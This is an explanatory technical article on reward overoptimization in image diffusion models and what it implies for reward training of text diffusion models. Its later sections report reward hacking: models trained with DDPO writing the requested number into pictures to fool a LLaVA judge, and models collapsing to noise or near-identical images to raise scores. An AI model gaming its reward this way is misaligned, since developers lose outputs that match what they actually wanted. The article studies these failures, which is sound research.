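# Reward overoptimization in image diffusion models and its lessons for aligning text diffusion models

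## What are diffusion models, and what is reward overoptimization?

A diffusion model generates a sample by starting from random noise and removing the noise over many steps. The method became standard for generating images in the early 2020s, and developers now build large language models on the same principle. After the initial training, developers often train the model further on a reward, a score for each output that comes from a network imitating human judgement or from an automatic check. The reward is a proxy for what the developers want, and reward overoptimization is training past the point where a higher reward still means better outputs. This problem has a longer record in image diffusion models than in text diffusion models, so the image failures can serve as warnings for text to the extent that the two kinds of model are similar.

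### Noise in images

Treat an image as a long list $x$ of pixel values. To corrupt it to noise level $t$, between 0 and 1, one shrinks the image a little and adds random numbers:

$$z_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \alpha_t^2 + \sigma_t^2 = 1.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise, drawn independently from the bell curve for each pixel. As $t$ rises, $\alpha_t$ falls and $\sigma_t$ grows, until almost nothing of the image is left at $t = 1$. A neural network called the denoiser takes $z_t$ and $t$ and predicts the clean image. Training reduces the squared error of this prediction. At high noise, many images are consistent with $z_t$, so the best prediction is their average, which looks blurry. At low noise, only fine detail is uncertain.

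Generation runs the corruption backwards. The sampler starts from pure noise and uses the denoiser to get an estimate $\hat{x}$ of the clean data. It then computes the noise this estimate implies, $\hat{\varepsilon} = (z_t - \alpha_t \hat{x})/\sigma_t$, and mixes the two at a slightly lower noise level $s$ to get $z_s = \alpha_s \hat{x} + \sigma_s \hat{\varepsilon}$. It repeats this until the noise is gone. This rule, DDIM, is deterministic once the starting noise is fixed. An older rule, DDPM, adds a little fresh Gaussian noise at each step, so every step has a probability with a simple formula, which reinforcement learning on images uses.

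### Noise in text

A text is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Pixel values are discrete too, as Dieleman (2026) points out in *Continuous diffusion language models*, but they represent light intensity, which is continuous, so one can ignore the steps between them. The tokens in a vocabulary have no such underlying order, so one cannot move a token slightly towards a neighbouring one.

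Masked diffusion avoids this problem by hiding tokens. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic recipe, which draws a masking ratio $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1, replaces each token with a special mask token with probability $t$, and trains the network to predict the hidden tokens from the visible tokens on both sides. To generate text, the sampler starts from a row of masks. At each step, the network predicts all the masked tokens at once, and the sampler keeps the most confident predictions and leaves the rest masked for the next step.

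In this basic form, a revealed token is never changed, so an early mistake becomes context for every later prediction. Newer masked models can revise revealed tokens. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) describes how one of them, LLaDA2.1, replaces a revealed token whenever it predicts a different one with confidence above a threshold. The paper instead proposes turning the doubtful token back into a mask and having the model predict it again.

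Another kind of corruption swaps tokens for random ones. The DiffusionGemma Team (2026), in *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, uses this uniform token noise. At noise level $t$, the probability of finding token $v$ at a given position is

$$P_t(v) = \begin{cases} \kappa_t + \dfrac{1 - \kappa_t}{V} & \text{if } v \text{ is the original token,} \\[6pt] \dfrac{1 - \kappa_t}{V} & \text{if } v \text{ is any other token.} \end{cases}$$

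Here $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $\kappa_t$ falls from 1 to 0 as $t$ rises. Each token is kept with probability $\kappa_t$ and is otherwise replaced by a random draw from the vocabulary. The network's input doesn't mark which tokens are noise, so any position may be wrong, and the sampler may revise any position until sampling ends.

Masked and uniform diffusion models pick the tokens within each step independently of each other, a weakness that affects image models much less. Suppose a sentence could name San Francisco or Los Angeles, and the model fills in both words in the same step. Each word may be sensible by itself, but the result may still be "San Angeles". Using more steps with fewer tokens in each reduces this risk but slows generation, and speed is the main attraction of text diffusion.

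Most current text diffusion models also generate text in blocks. They denoise one block, stop changing it, and move on to the next with the finished blocks as context. Block sizes range between two extremes: one token, which would give an ordinary autoregressive model that conditions each token on the ones before it, and the whole text, which would give pure diffusion. Intermediate sizes allow open-ended length, as in autoregressive generation. Nie and colleagues' model, for instance, keeps appending blocks of masks until a stop token appears.

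The remaining approach keeps Gaussian noise but adds it to token embeddings, which are vectors of real numbers, instead of to pixels. In *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) place every token of a 131,072-entry vocabulary on a sphere in 16 dimensions and apply the image formula above to these embeddings. After the last step, the model picks the most probable token at each position.

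Continuous diffusion for text has been out of favour for most of its history. According to Dieleman, several groups tried it in 2022, but after 2023 nearly all new work used masks or token swaps. One likely reason is a May 2023 measurement in which a continuous model was 64 times less efficient to train than an autoregressive one. The DiffusionGemma Team also objects that real tokens occupy a vanishing part of the embedding space, so a sampler can drift into regions that correspond to no word. Yang and colleagues' denoiser ties each guess to real tokens by outputting a probability for every token and using those probabilities to average the embeddings. At 3 and 8 billion parameters, their models outperformed comparable masked and autoregressive models on standard mathematics and coding tests, which suggests that neither problem rules out the approach. Continuous models are also the text models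 most similar to image models, so lessons from images should apply to them with the least adaptation.

### Why the probability of a text is out of reach

An autoregressive model can compute the exact probability it assigns to a given text by multiplying each token's probability given the earlier tokens. A single pass through the network produces all of these token probabilities. Most methods of reward training for language models rely on the resulting text probability.

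A diffusion model can arrive at the same text by many routes. Take a masked block of 32 tokens that the model fills in 8 steps. Each token can appear at any of the 8 steps, which makes $8^{32}$ routes, about $8 \times 10^{28}$. The probability of the text is a sum over all of them, and almost every route needs its own passes through the network. (Image models have an integral over noisy images where text models have this sum.)

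What one can compute is a lower bound, the evidence lower bound or ELBO. For masked diffusion it is

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_t}\!\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i:\,x_t^i = \text{mask}} \log p_\theta(x^i \mid x_t)\right] \;\le\; \log p_\theta(x).$$

Nie and colleagues' training loss is the negative of this expression, averaged over the training texts. The factor $1/t$ compensates for differences in the masking ratio. At $t = 0.1$, only about a tenth of the tokens contribute to the sum, so dividing by 0.1 scales the sum up to the length of the full text.

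The reason it falls short of the true value is easiest to follow when the model reveals one token at a time in random order. Write $p_\theta(x \mid o)$ for the product of the token probabilities along order $o$. Then

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \log \mathbb{E}_o\big[p_\theta(x \mid o)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_o\big[\log p_\theta(x \mid o)\big] = \mathrm{ELBO}(x),$$

since the logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms. The two sides meet only if every order gives the text the same probability. A perfect network would have that property, but nothing forces a real one to.

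The ELBO, a lower bound on likelihood, also assumes that tokens are revealed in random order. In practice, samplers reveal the tokens the model is most confident about first, so the texts users receive come from a somewhat different distribution. Nie and colleagues saw a practical effect of this mismatch on multiple-choice tests. Ranking candidate answers by the ELBO gave 74.3% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage. Adding up the model's confidence as it revealed each answer, most confident tokens first, gave 76.6%, although that sum does not estimate a likelihood. The gains on two other tests were smaller, at 1.3 and 0.6 points. In training, developers estimate the ELBO from a few random maskings, which makes it noisy as well as low.

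### The current text diffusion models

Ant Group's LLaDA 2 series consists of masked models. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach to 100 billion parameters, and *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added the token editing described above. The newest model, LLaDA2.2-flash, can also insert and delete tokens, and its developers trained it with ELBO-based reinforcement learning on tasks that involve tools. According to its model card (inclusionAI, *LLaDA2.2-flash*), it solves 30.1% of the software problems in SWE-bench Pro and runs at 485 tokens per second, while the group's comparable model Ling-2.6-flash solves 31.9% and runs at 283. Nie and colleagues at Renmin University and ByteDance trained iLLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters, from scratch on 12 trillion tokens. Before instruction tuning it matches the autoregressive Qwen2.5 7B on average (63.9 to 63.3).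 Afterwards it trails by ten points, which they attribute largely to the reinforcement learning that Qwen2.5 had and iLLaDA has not. Inception sells the Mercury models. *Introducing Mercury 2.5* (Ermon) gave that version's speed as 1,107 tokens per second. In October 2026, *Diffusion at Scale* (Inception) introduced its successor, Mercury 3, which is more than 40 times larger than the first Mercury and about as fast as version 2.5. Google announced DiffusionGemma and released its weights on 10 June 2026 (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026, *DiffusionGemma*). The model is a conversion of the autoregressive Gemma 4 and has 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active at a time. It writes blocks of 256 tokens in about 12 passes, and its training included a reward stage. Sigma, the continuous model of Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA, followed in October 2026.

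### Training on a reward

A reward model is a network trained to predict human judgements. People compare two outputs for the same prompt, and the network learns a score $r$ such that the probability that a person prefers output $a$ to output $b$ is $1/(1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))})$. This is the Bradley–Terry model (1952). The alternative is a verifiable reward, a score computed by a check such as a unit test or a comparison with a known answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that such checks measure less than they appear to. A test of the final answer gives the same score to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

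Developers rarely maximize the score alone. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before the reward training, the reference model, and charge the trained model for moving away from it. With $p$ for the distribution of the trained model's outputs to a given prompt and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for that of the reference model, the objective is

$$\max_p \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[r(x)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\!\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}\right].$$

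KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the trained model favours outputs that the reference model finds unlikely. The second term is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The best possible solution has a closed form:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To check this, solve the formula for $r(x)$ and put the result into the objective, which turns into $\beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$. The first part does not depend on $p$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $p = p^*$.

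The ideal result of reward training is the reference model with its outputs reweighted exponentially by score. If the reference model produces two outputs equally often and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scored output becomes 2.7 times as frequent as the other at $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as frequent at $\beta = 0.1$. The formula gives the same factor whether the extra point reflects quality or a mistake of the reward model.

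### Overoptimization measured

The classic measurement of reward overoptimization is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers wanted to track true quality while a language model trained on an imperfect reward, but human ratings at every stage would have cost too much. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and then optimized autoregressive GPT-3 models against the proxies. During optimization, they used the gold score only for measurement.

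They applied pressure in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves the weights alone, draws $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. With either method the gold score first rose with the proxy score and later fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Measured against the distance $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ from the initial model, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

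$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. The best-of-$n$ curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed that it held beyond that range, at $n = 60{,}000$.

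Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. The size of the model under training mattered little for overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter model reached its best gold score at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion parameters. The popular KL penalty let the model reach a higher proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold score there. Gao and colleagues liken its effect to stopping early and add that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

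If the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, optimizing it would waste effort on the noise but would never lower the gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore expect most of the decline in the gold score to come from outputs unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy would keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. This is their interpretation, and they did not isolate the effect experimentally. Because they measure quality with a gold reward model, their design also misses errors that arise when the labels themselves differ from what people want.

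Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to study how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, the attainable gain grows as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL. Optimizing past a KL of roughly $\log M$ brings no further gain because the information in the comparisons is used up. Their experiments ran from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, over which $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only 40%, so collecting more data raises the limit slowly. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit the results very closely ($R^2 = 0.992$), but plain $\log M$ fit almost as well (0.990). They selected and reweighted samples from a fixed model instead of training one, so it remains unclear how closely reinforcement learning follows the same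 law.

All of this evidence comes from autoregressive models. There is good reason to expect the same rise and fall in diffusion models, because it happens when a search finds the errors in a learned score, and that does not depend on the order in which a model generates its tokens. But we cannot tell from these curves how high the peak would be in a diffusion model or where it would occur.

### Where a failure can start

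A run of reward training can go wrong in the reward model, in the objective, or in the way training estimates its updates.

When the reward model is at fault, it gives wrong scores to outputs that training makes common. Reward hacking is when the generator raises its score by exploiting such a flaw instead of doing the task better. The sign is a training score that rises while human ratings or a held-out reward fall. A held-out reward is the score from a second reward model that isn't used in training. A larger reward model or more preference data should help.

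Even with a perfectly accurate reward model, optimizing the objective can cause diversity collapse, in which outputs for the same prompt grow alike even though each may be good. The optimum is exponential in $r/\beta$, so small differences in score become large differences in frequency, and with $\beta = 0$ nothing in the objective favors keeping more than one good answer.

Faulty updates come from computational errors. Many training methods need the importance ratio, which is the probability of an output under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. A text diffusion model provides only ELBO estimates for both, and an error of 3 in the difference of the logarithms changes the ratio by a factor of about 20. Such errors typically cause training collapse, in which the training reward itself falls abruptly. A run that collapses early may never reach the falling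 part of Gao and colleagues' curve, so a lack of overoptimization in that run is weak evidence that the model is resistant to it.

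## How are image diffusion models trained on a reward?

Researchers train image diffusion models on a reward in two main ways. Policy-gradient methods sample images, score them, and make the sampling steps that led to high scores more likely. They need only the scores, so the reward doesn't have to be differentiable. Direct backpropagation computes the reward's gradient back through the sampling steps and uses it to update the network's weights, so it needs a differentiable reward.

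The first widely used methods all date from 2023, and their developers tested them mostly on early versions of Stable Diffusion. DDPO and DPOK use policy gradients, while ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp use backpropagation. These five methods now matter mainly as baselines and as the source of the ideas below. In May 2025, two groups adapted GRPO (group relative policy optimization) from language models to image models, and most of the newer research builds on their versions, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes rapid growth since then, including applications to video, speech and 3D objects.

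It is harder to tell which methods companies use. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DanceGRPO* that production models relied mostly on ReFL and direct preference optimization (DPO) because earlier policy-gradient methods were unstable at scale. DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected images without a separate reward model. A 2026 survey by Ma, Wei and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, still lists Stable Diffusion 3, HunyuanVideo and Wan among the industrial models whose developers used either reinforcement learning from human feedback or DPO.

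### Denoising as a series of actions

Reinforcement learning usually needs the probability of an output, which is impractical to compute for both image and text diffusion models. An early workaround, reward-weighted regression, trains the model on its own images with the ordinary denoising loss, giving more weight to high-scoring images. But this loss is only a bound on the likelihood, so the method optimizes the reward very approximately.

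Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, worked with the probability of each denoising step instead. Their method is DDPO, denoising diffusion policy optimization. Number the steps from $T$ down to 1, so that $z_T$ is pure noise and $z_0$ is the finished image. With a sampler that adds fresh noise, each step has the distribution

$$p_\theta(z_{k-1} \mid z_k, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(z_k, k, c),\; \eta_k^2 I\big).$$

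Here $c$ is the prompt, $\mu_\theta$ is the slightly cleaner image that the network proposes, and $\eta_k$ is the size of the fresh noise. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the current noisy image is the state (together with the prompt and step number), the next noisy image is the action, and the denoiser is the policy, the rule for choosing actions. Only the finished image earns a reward. The log-probability of a step is, up to a constant, $-\|z_{k-1} - \mu_\theta\|^2 / 2\eta_k^2$, which is exact and cheap to compute. The gradient of the expected reward is then

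$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(z_0, c) \sum_{k=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z_{k-1} \mid z_k, c) \right].$$

At every step, the fresh noise moves the image a little away from the network's proposal. If the finished image scores above average for its prompt, the update shifts each step's proposal in the direction the noise moved the image, and if it scores below average, in the opposite direction. Over many images, the displacements that don't affect the score roughly cancel, and the ones that raise it add up.

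Sampling is expensive, so Black and colleagues made four updates from each batch of 256 images. After the first update, the images come from a slightly outdated model, and the importance ratio corrects for this step by step:

$$\rho_k = \frac{p_\theta(z_{k-1} \mid z_k, c)}{p_{\mathrm{old}}(z_{k-1} \mid z_k, c)}.$$

The correction becomes inaccurate when the two models differ too much, so DDPO clips the ratio to within 0.0001 of 1, a far narrower range than is usual in reinforcement learning. DDPO reached higher rewards than reward-weighted regression on all three tasks where the two were compared: making image files small, making them large, and raising an aesthetic score.

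Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, developed nearly the same method at the same time and added a KL penalty. The KL divergence between the finished images of two models is as hard to compute as the image probabilities, so they penalized an upper bound on it:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(z_0 \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(z_0 \mid c)\big) \le \sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{z_k \sim p_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(z_{k-1} \mid z_k, c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(z_{k-1} \mid z_k, c)\big)\Big].$$

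Each term on the right compares two Gaussians of equal variance, so it equals the squared distance between their means divided by $2\eta_k^2$. Because the sum is only a bound, it can penalize a model for changing the intermediate steps that produce an image even if the distribution of finished images stays the same.

### Making a deterministic sampler random

Newer image models, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, use a variant of diffusion called flow matching. It mixes image and noise in a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)x + t\varepsilon$ with $t$ again between 0 and 1, and trains the network to predict the velocity $v = \varepsilon - x$. The sampler takes small steps of size $h$ against the predicted velocity:

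$$z_{t-h} = z_t - h\,\hat{v}.$$

This rule adds no fresh noise, so each step has only one possible outcome. There is therefore no Gaussian probability for computing an importance ratio, and the starting noise is the only source of variation that training can learn from.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, replaced the rule during training with a random one that gives the same distribution of noisy images at every noise level. In the notation used here, it is

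$$z_{t-h} = z_t - h\left(\hat{v} + \frac{\eta_t^2}{2t}\,\hat{\varepsilon}\right) + \eta_t\sqrt{h}\,\xi, \qquad \hat{\varepsilon} = z_t + (1-t)\,\hat{v}, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The quantity $\hat{\varepsilon}$ is the network's estimate of the noise contained in $z_t$. Substituting the true velocity into its definition gives $(1-t)x + t\varepsilon + (1-t)(\varepsilon - x) = \varepsilon$. The last term of the update adds fresh noise with variance $\eta_t^2 h$. The $\hat{\varepsilon}$ term lowers the standard deviation of the existing noise, which is $t$, by $\eta_t^2 h / 2t$. For small steps, this lowers the variance by $\eta_t^2 h$, which offsets the fresh noise. The image therefore stays on its noise schedule while part of its noise changes at random. Every step is Gaussian again, so the ratio and the KL penalty have simple formulas as before.

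Liu and colleagues set $\eta_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ and found that $a = 0.7$ worked well. With $a = 0.1$, the model explored too little and the reward rose slowly. Raising $a$ from 0.7 to 1.0 gave no further improvement, and much larger values ruined the images and reduced the reward to zero. They also cut sampling during training from 40 steps to 10, which made training more than four times faster. The 10-step images have visible colour drift and blurred detail, but training only requires telling which images in a group are better than the others. At test time, the model uses 40 steps again.

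### One GRPO update, worked through

For each prompt, the model draws a group of $G$ images. GRPO converts their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each image is than its group:

$$A^i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

It then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\min\Big(\rho_k^i A^i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_k^i,\, 1-\delta,\, 1+\delta)\,A^i\Big)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL},$$

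where $\rho_k^i$ is the importance ratio of image $i$ at step $k$, $\delta$ is the clip range, and the KL penalty compares the model with the reference model step by step.

In a hypothetical example, four images generated for the prompt "a photo of five giraffes" are scored with the reward Liu and colleagues used for counting, $1 - |N_{\mathrm{drawn}} - N_{\mathrm{asked}}| / N_{\mathrm{asked}}$. The scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

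| Image | Giraffes drawn | Score | Advantage | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | −1.00 | less probable |
| B | 2 | 0.4 | −0.33 | slightly less probable |
| C | 8 | 0.4 | −0.33 | slightly less probable |
| D | 5 | 1.0 | +1.67 | more probable |

At the first update, the new and old models are identical, so every ratio is 1 and the clipping has no effect. The update raises the log-probability of all of D's steps with weight 1.67 and lowers that of A's steps with weight 1. Suppose the network proposed a value of 0.50 for some pixel at one step, and the fresh noise made it 0.53. The update moves the proposal slightly above 0.50 if this was a step in generating D, and slightly below if it was a step in generating A.

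Clipping matters from the second update on the same images. With $\delta = 0.0001$, suppose the ratio at one of D's steps has already risen to 1.0002. The minimum then selects the clipped value, $1.0001 \times 1.67$, which doesn't depend on the weights, so this step no longer pushes the ratio up. If the ratio had instead dropped to 0.9998, the minimum would select the unclipped value, and this step would still push the ratio back up.

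Dividing by the standard deviation has a side effect that matters for overoptimization. Scores of 0.92, 0.94, 0.94 and 1.00 would give exactly the same advantages as those in the table. Late in training, when the images in a group have become almost equally good, the remaining differences may be mostly errors of the reward model, and GRPO still amplifies them to full strength. (If all four scores are equal, the group has no advantages to learn from.)

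Credit assignment is also crude, because every step of D gets the same advantage, including steps that only affected the grass. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) and *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) address this by changing the unit that receives credit. *OP-GRPO* (2026) instead reuses older samples to save computation. All three still score each image against others in its group.

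Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO share this scheme but differ in their settings. In Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues used 24 images per prompt and kept the KL penalty. In DanceGRPO, Xue and colleagues used 12 images per prompt, all starting from the same initial noise, and dropped the penalty by default because they saw little difference without it. They updated on a random 60% of the steps. When they used several reward models, they computed the advantages for each separately and then added them, so that a reward with a wider scale would not dominate.

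The gains on checkable tasks were large. Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a test of whether an image contains the right objects in the right number, colour and position. It also raised the model's accuracy at writing requested text inside an image from 59% to 92%. The GenEval gain partly extended to cases outside the training set. After the model was trained on prompts with two to four objects, its accuracy at drawing five or six rose from 13% to 48%.

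### Sending the reward's gradient through the sampler

Most learned reward models are neural networks, so one can compute how the score would respond to a small change in any pixel. A 512 × 512 colour image has 786,432 pixel values, and the gradient gives a slope for each, where a policy gradient has only one number for the whole image. Direct backpropagation uses the chain rule to pass these slopes on to the weights:

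$$\nabla_\theta\, r(z_0, c) = \left(\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{z_0}\, r(z_0, c).$$

The first factor is hard to compute. The finished image depends on the weights through every pass of the denoiser, 50 in a typical early setup. Storing all the intermediate results takes a lot of memory, and multiplying slopes across so many passes can make the gradient explode. Fan and colleagues said they chose policy gradients because of memory use and numerical instability.

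The backpropagation methods differ mostly in how much of the sampler they differentiate. ReFL (reward feedback learning), introduced with the ImageReward model in 2023, stops the sampler at a random late step, has the network predict the clean image in one jump, scores that prediction, and differentiates only the jump. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) presents DRaFT, which always scores the finished image. DRaFT can differentiate the whole sampler if one recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them and trains only a small set of added weights (LoRA). AlignProp, also from 2023, backpropagates through the sampler too, and takes gradients through random timesteps according to *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024).

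Clark and colleagues got more reward for the same computation by differentiating through only the last denoising step than by differentiating through more of them. This still changes how the model handles earlier steps, because all the steps share the same weights. A variant called DRaFT-LV makes several slightly noisy copies of the finished image, denoises each one, and sums their reward gradients. With two copies, it learned about twice as fast as the last-step version for about 10% more computation.

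### What the rewards measure

The choice between the two families depends partly on the reward. For example, the number of giraffes in an image is always a whole number, so it has no useful gradient. This reward suits policy gradients, which don't require differentiating the reward.

| Reward | How it works | What it measures | Usable gradient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic score | Linear model on image features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions | Visual appeal on a scale of 1 to 10, regardless of the prompt | Yes |
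| PickScore | CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between two images for one prompt | Overall preference, including fit to the prompt | Yes |
| HPS (Human Preference Score) | CLIP fine-tuned on a different set of human preferences | Overall preference, with a strong aesthetic component | Yes |
| ImageReward | BLIP, another image-and-text network, fine-tuned on human assessments | Fit to the prompt, visual fidelity and harmlessness | Yes |
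| Object detector | Finds objects and compares them with the prompt | Number, colour and position of objects | Not for counts |
| Vision-language judge | Language model that can view images and describes or rates them | Whatever one asks it, usually fit to the prompt | Depends on the design |

A reward model's training data affect which images it scores highly. According to Black and colleagues, the LAION score comes from 176,000 human ratings in which most of the highest-rated images are artworks, and optimizing for this score with DDPO changed the diffusion model's animal pictures from photographs to drawings. Clark and colleagues found that the second version of HPS encourages colourful images that look less like photographs.

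Vision-language judges are more flexible. Black and colleagues used one called LLaVA to describe each image, then took the similarity between its description and the prompt as the reward. Other judges answer a yes-or-no question, with the probability of "yes" as the reward. For rewards without a gradient, *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes training a differentiable network to imitate the reward and backpropagating through that network.

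None of these rewards reliably detects whether an image is well formed. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs in which one image had a visible defect, such as a distorted object, and the other did not. Counting ties as half, ImageReward scored the defect-free image higher in 68% of pairs, HPS in 53% and the LAION score in 42%, where chance is 50%. The detector Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. Training on such a reward therefore puts little pressure on a model to avoid these defects.

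### Which family presses harder on the reward?

Backpropagation raises the score much faster, at least compared with the early policy-gradient methods. Clark and colleagues maximized the LAION score more than 200 times faster with DRaFT than with DDPO. Policy gradients can only reinforce what the model happens to sample. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *DiffExp*, trained a model with DDPO on the single prompt "a dolphin riding a bike". It failed to find images with a bicycle and changed the style of its pictures instead. (Training on many related prompts at once can help, because a success on an easier prompt carries over.)

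Speed, however, does not determine how high the score eventually gets. Xue and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one reward at a time with four methods:

| Training reward | Before training | DPO | DDPO | ReFL | DanceGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.239 | 0.241 | 0.297 | 0.357 | 0.365 |
| CLIP score (match between image and prompt) | 0.363 | 0.367 | 0.381 | 0.418 | 0.421 |

DanceGRPO matched or slightly passed ReFL without using the reward's gradient. Its developers ran the comparison, so the older methods may have had less tuning, but the result is evidence against the view that policy gradients optimize only weakly. DDPO's low scores may explain why early policy-gradient work seemed less prone to overoptimization.

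Some researchers suspect that backpropagation is also inherently more prone to reward hacking. Hong and colleagues trace this hypothesis to an earlier paper on policy gradients for diffusion models, which held that ReFL and DRaFT are more susceptible because they have direct access to the reward's gradient. This is plausible because changes to an image that mean nothing to a person can often raise a network's score sharply. The gradient points directly to such changes, while random sampling finds them only by chance. Clark and colleagues deliberately used DRaFT to make adversarial examples, which are images that a network misjudges. When they trained on the aesthetic score, their model first improved and then collapsed to near-identical images.

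But policy gradients produce the same kinds of failure. Black and colleagues found that models trained with DDPO exploited LLaVA by writing the requested number into the picture. When they trained on ImageReward, the held-out LAION score fell on one of four prompts within 25,000 reward queries. Without its KL penalty, Flow-GRPO reached 95% on GenEval while an automatic rating of image quality dropped from 4.07 to 2.77, even though the GenEval reward has no gradient to exploit. Hong and colleagues found reward hacking with every reward they used for reinforcement learning, but their model, Janus-Pro, is an autoregressive image generator, so this is only indirect evidence about diffusion.

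Jena and colleagues prove that maximizing expected reward with no other constraint leads to a distribution that puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring image. This is the $\beta = 0$ case of the objective in the previous section, and the result holds for any optimizer, even with a perfect reward model. They conclude that the collapse Clark and colleagues had blamed on deficient rewards comes from the objective itself. The proof explains the loss of variety well, but it doesn't settle whether training with reward gradients exploits a reward model's errors more easily, because it describes the optimum and real runs stop before reaching it.

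A fair test would use both families of methods to train models to the same score on the training reward, then compare the models on human ratings or a held-out reward. Clark and Xue compare how fast or how high the training reward rose, so their results can't show whether one method is more prone to reward hacking or has just optimized the reward further. On present evidence, reward gradients cause overoptimization sooner, but it is still unknown whether they make it worse at a given score.

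## How do image diffusion models exploit a reward model?

The exploits a model learns depend mostly on the flaws in its reward. Some rewards measure almost nothing that makes a picture good, and some judges can treat words written in a picture as its content. Scores learned from human preferences tend to be higher for one style whatever the prompt, and most rewards don't detect malformed objects.

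### Rewards that ignore most of the picture

The simplest cases involve no learned reward. Black and colleagues used DDPO to reward Stable Diffusion 1.4 for producing images with small or large JPEG files at a fixed resolution. JPEG needs few bytes for smooth areas and many for fine, irregular detail. When rewarded for small files, the model removed the backgrounds behind its animals and smoothed the animals themselves. When rewarded for large files, it added sharp edges and fine noise, and eventually produced only noise. The score remained accurate, since noise is hard to compress, but it didn't depend on whether the picture showed an animal.

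For the sample images in their paper, Black and colleagues hand-picked the last checkpoint before each model began to deteriorate, so the good samples depended on a person deciding when to stop.

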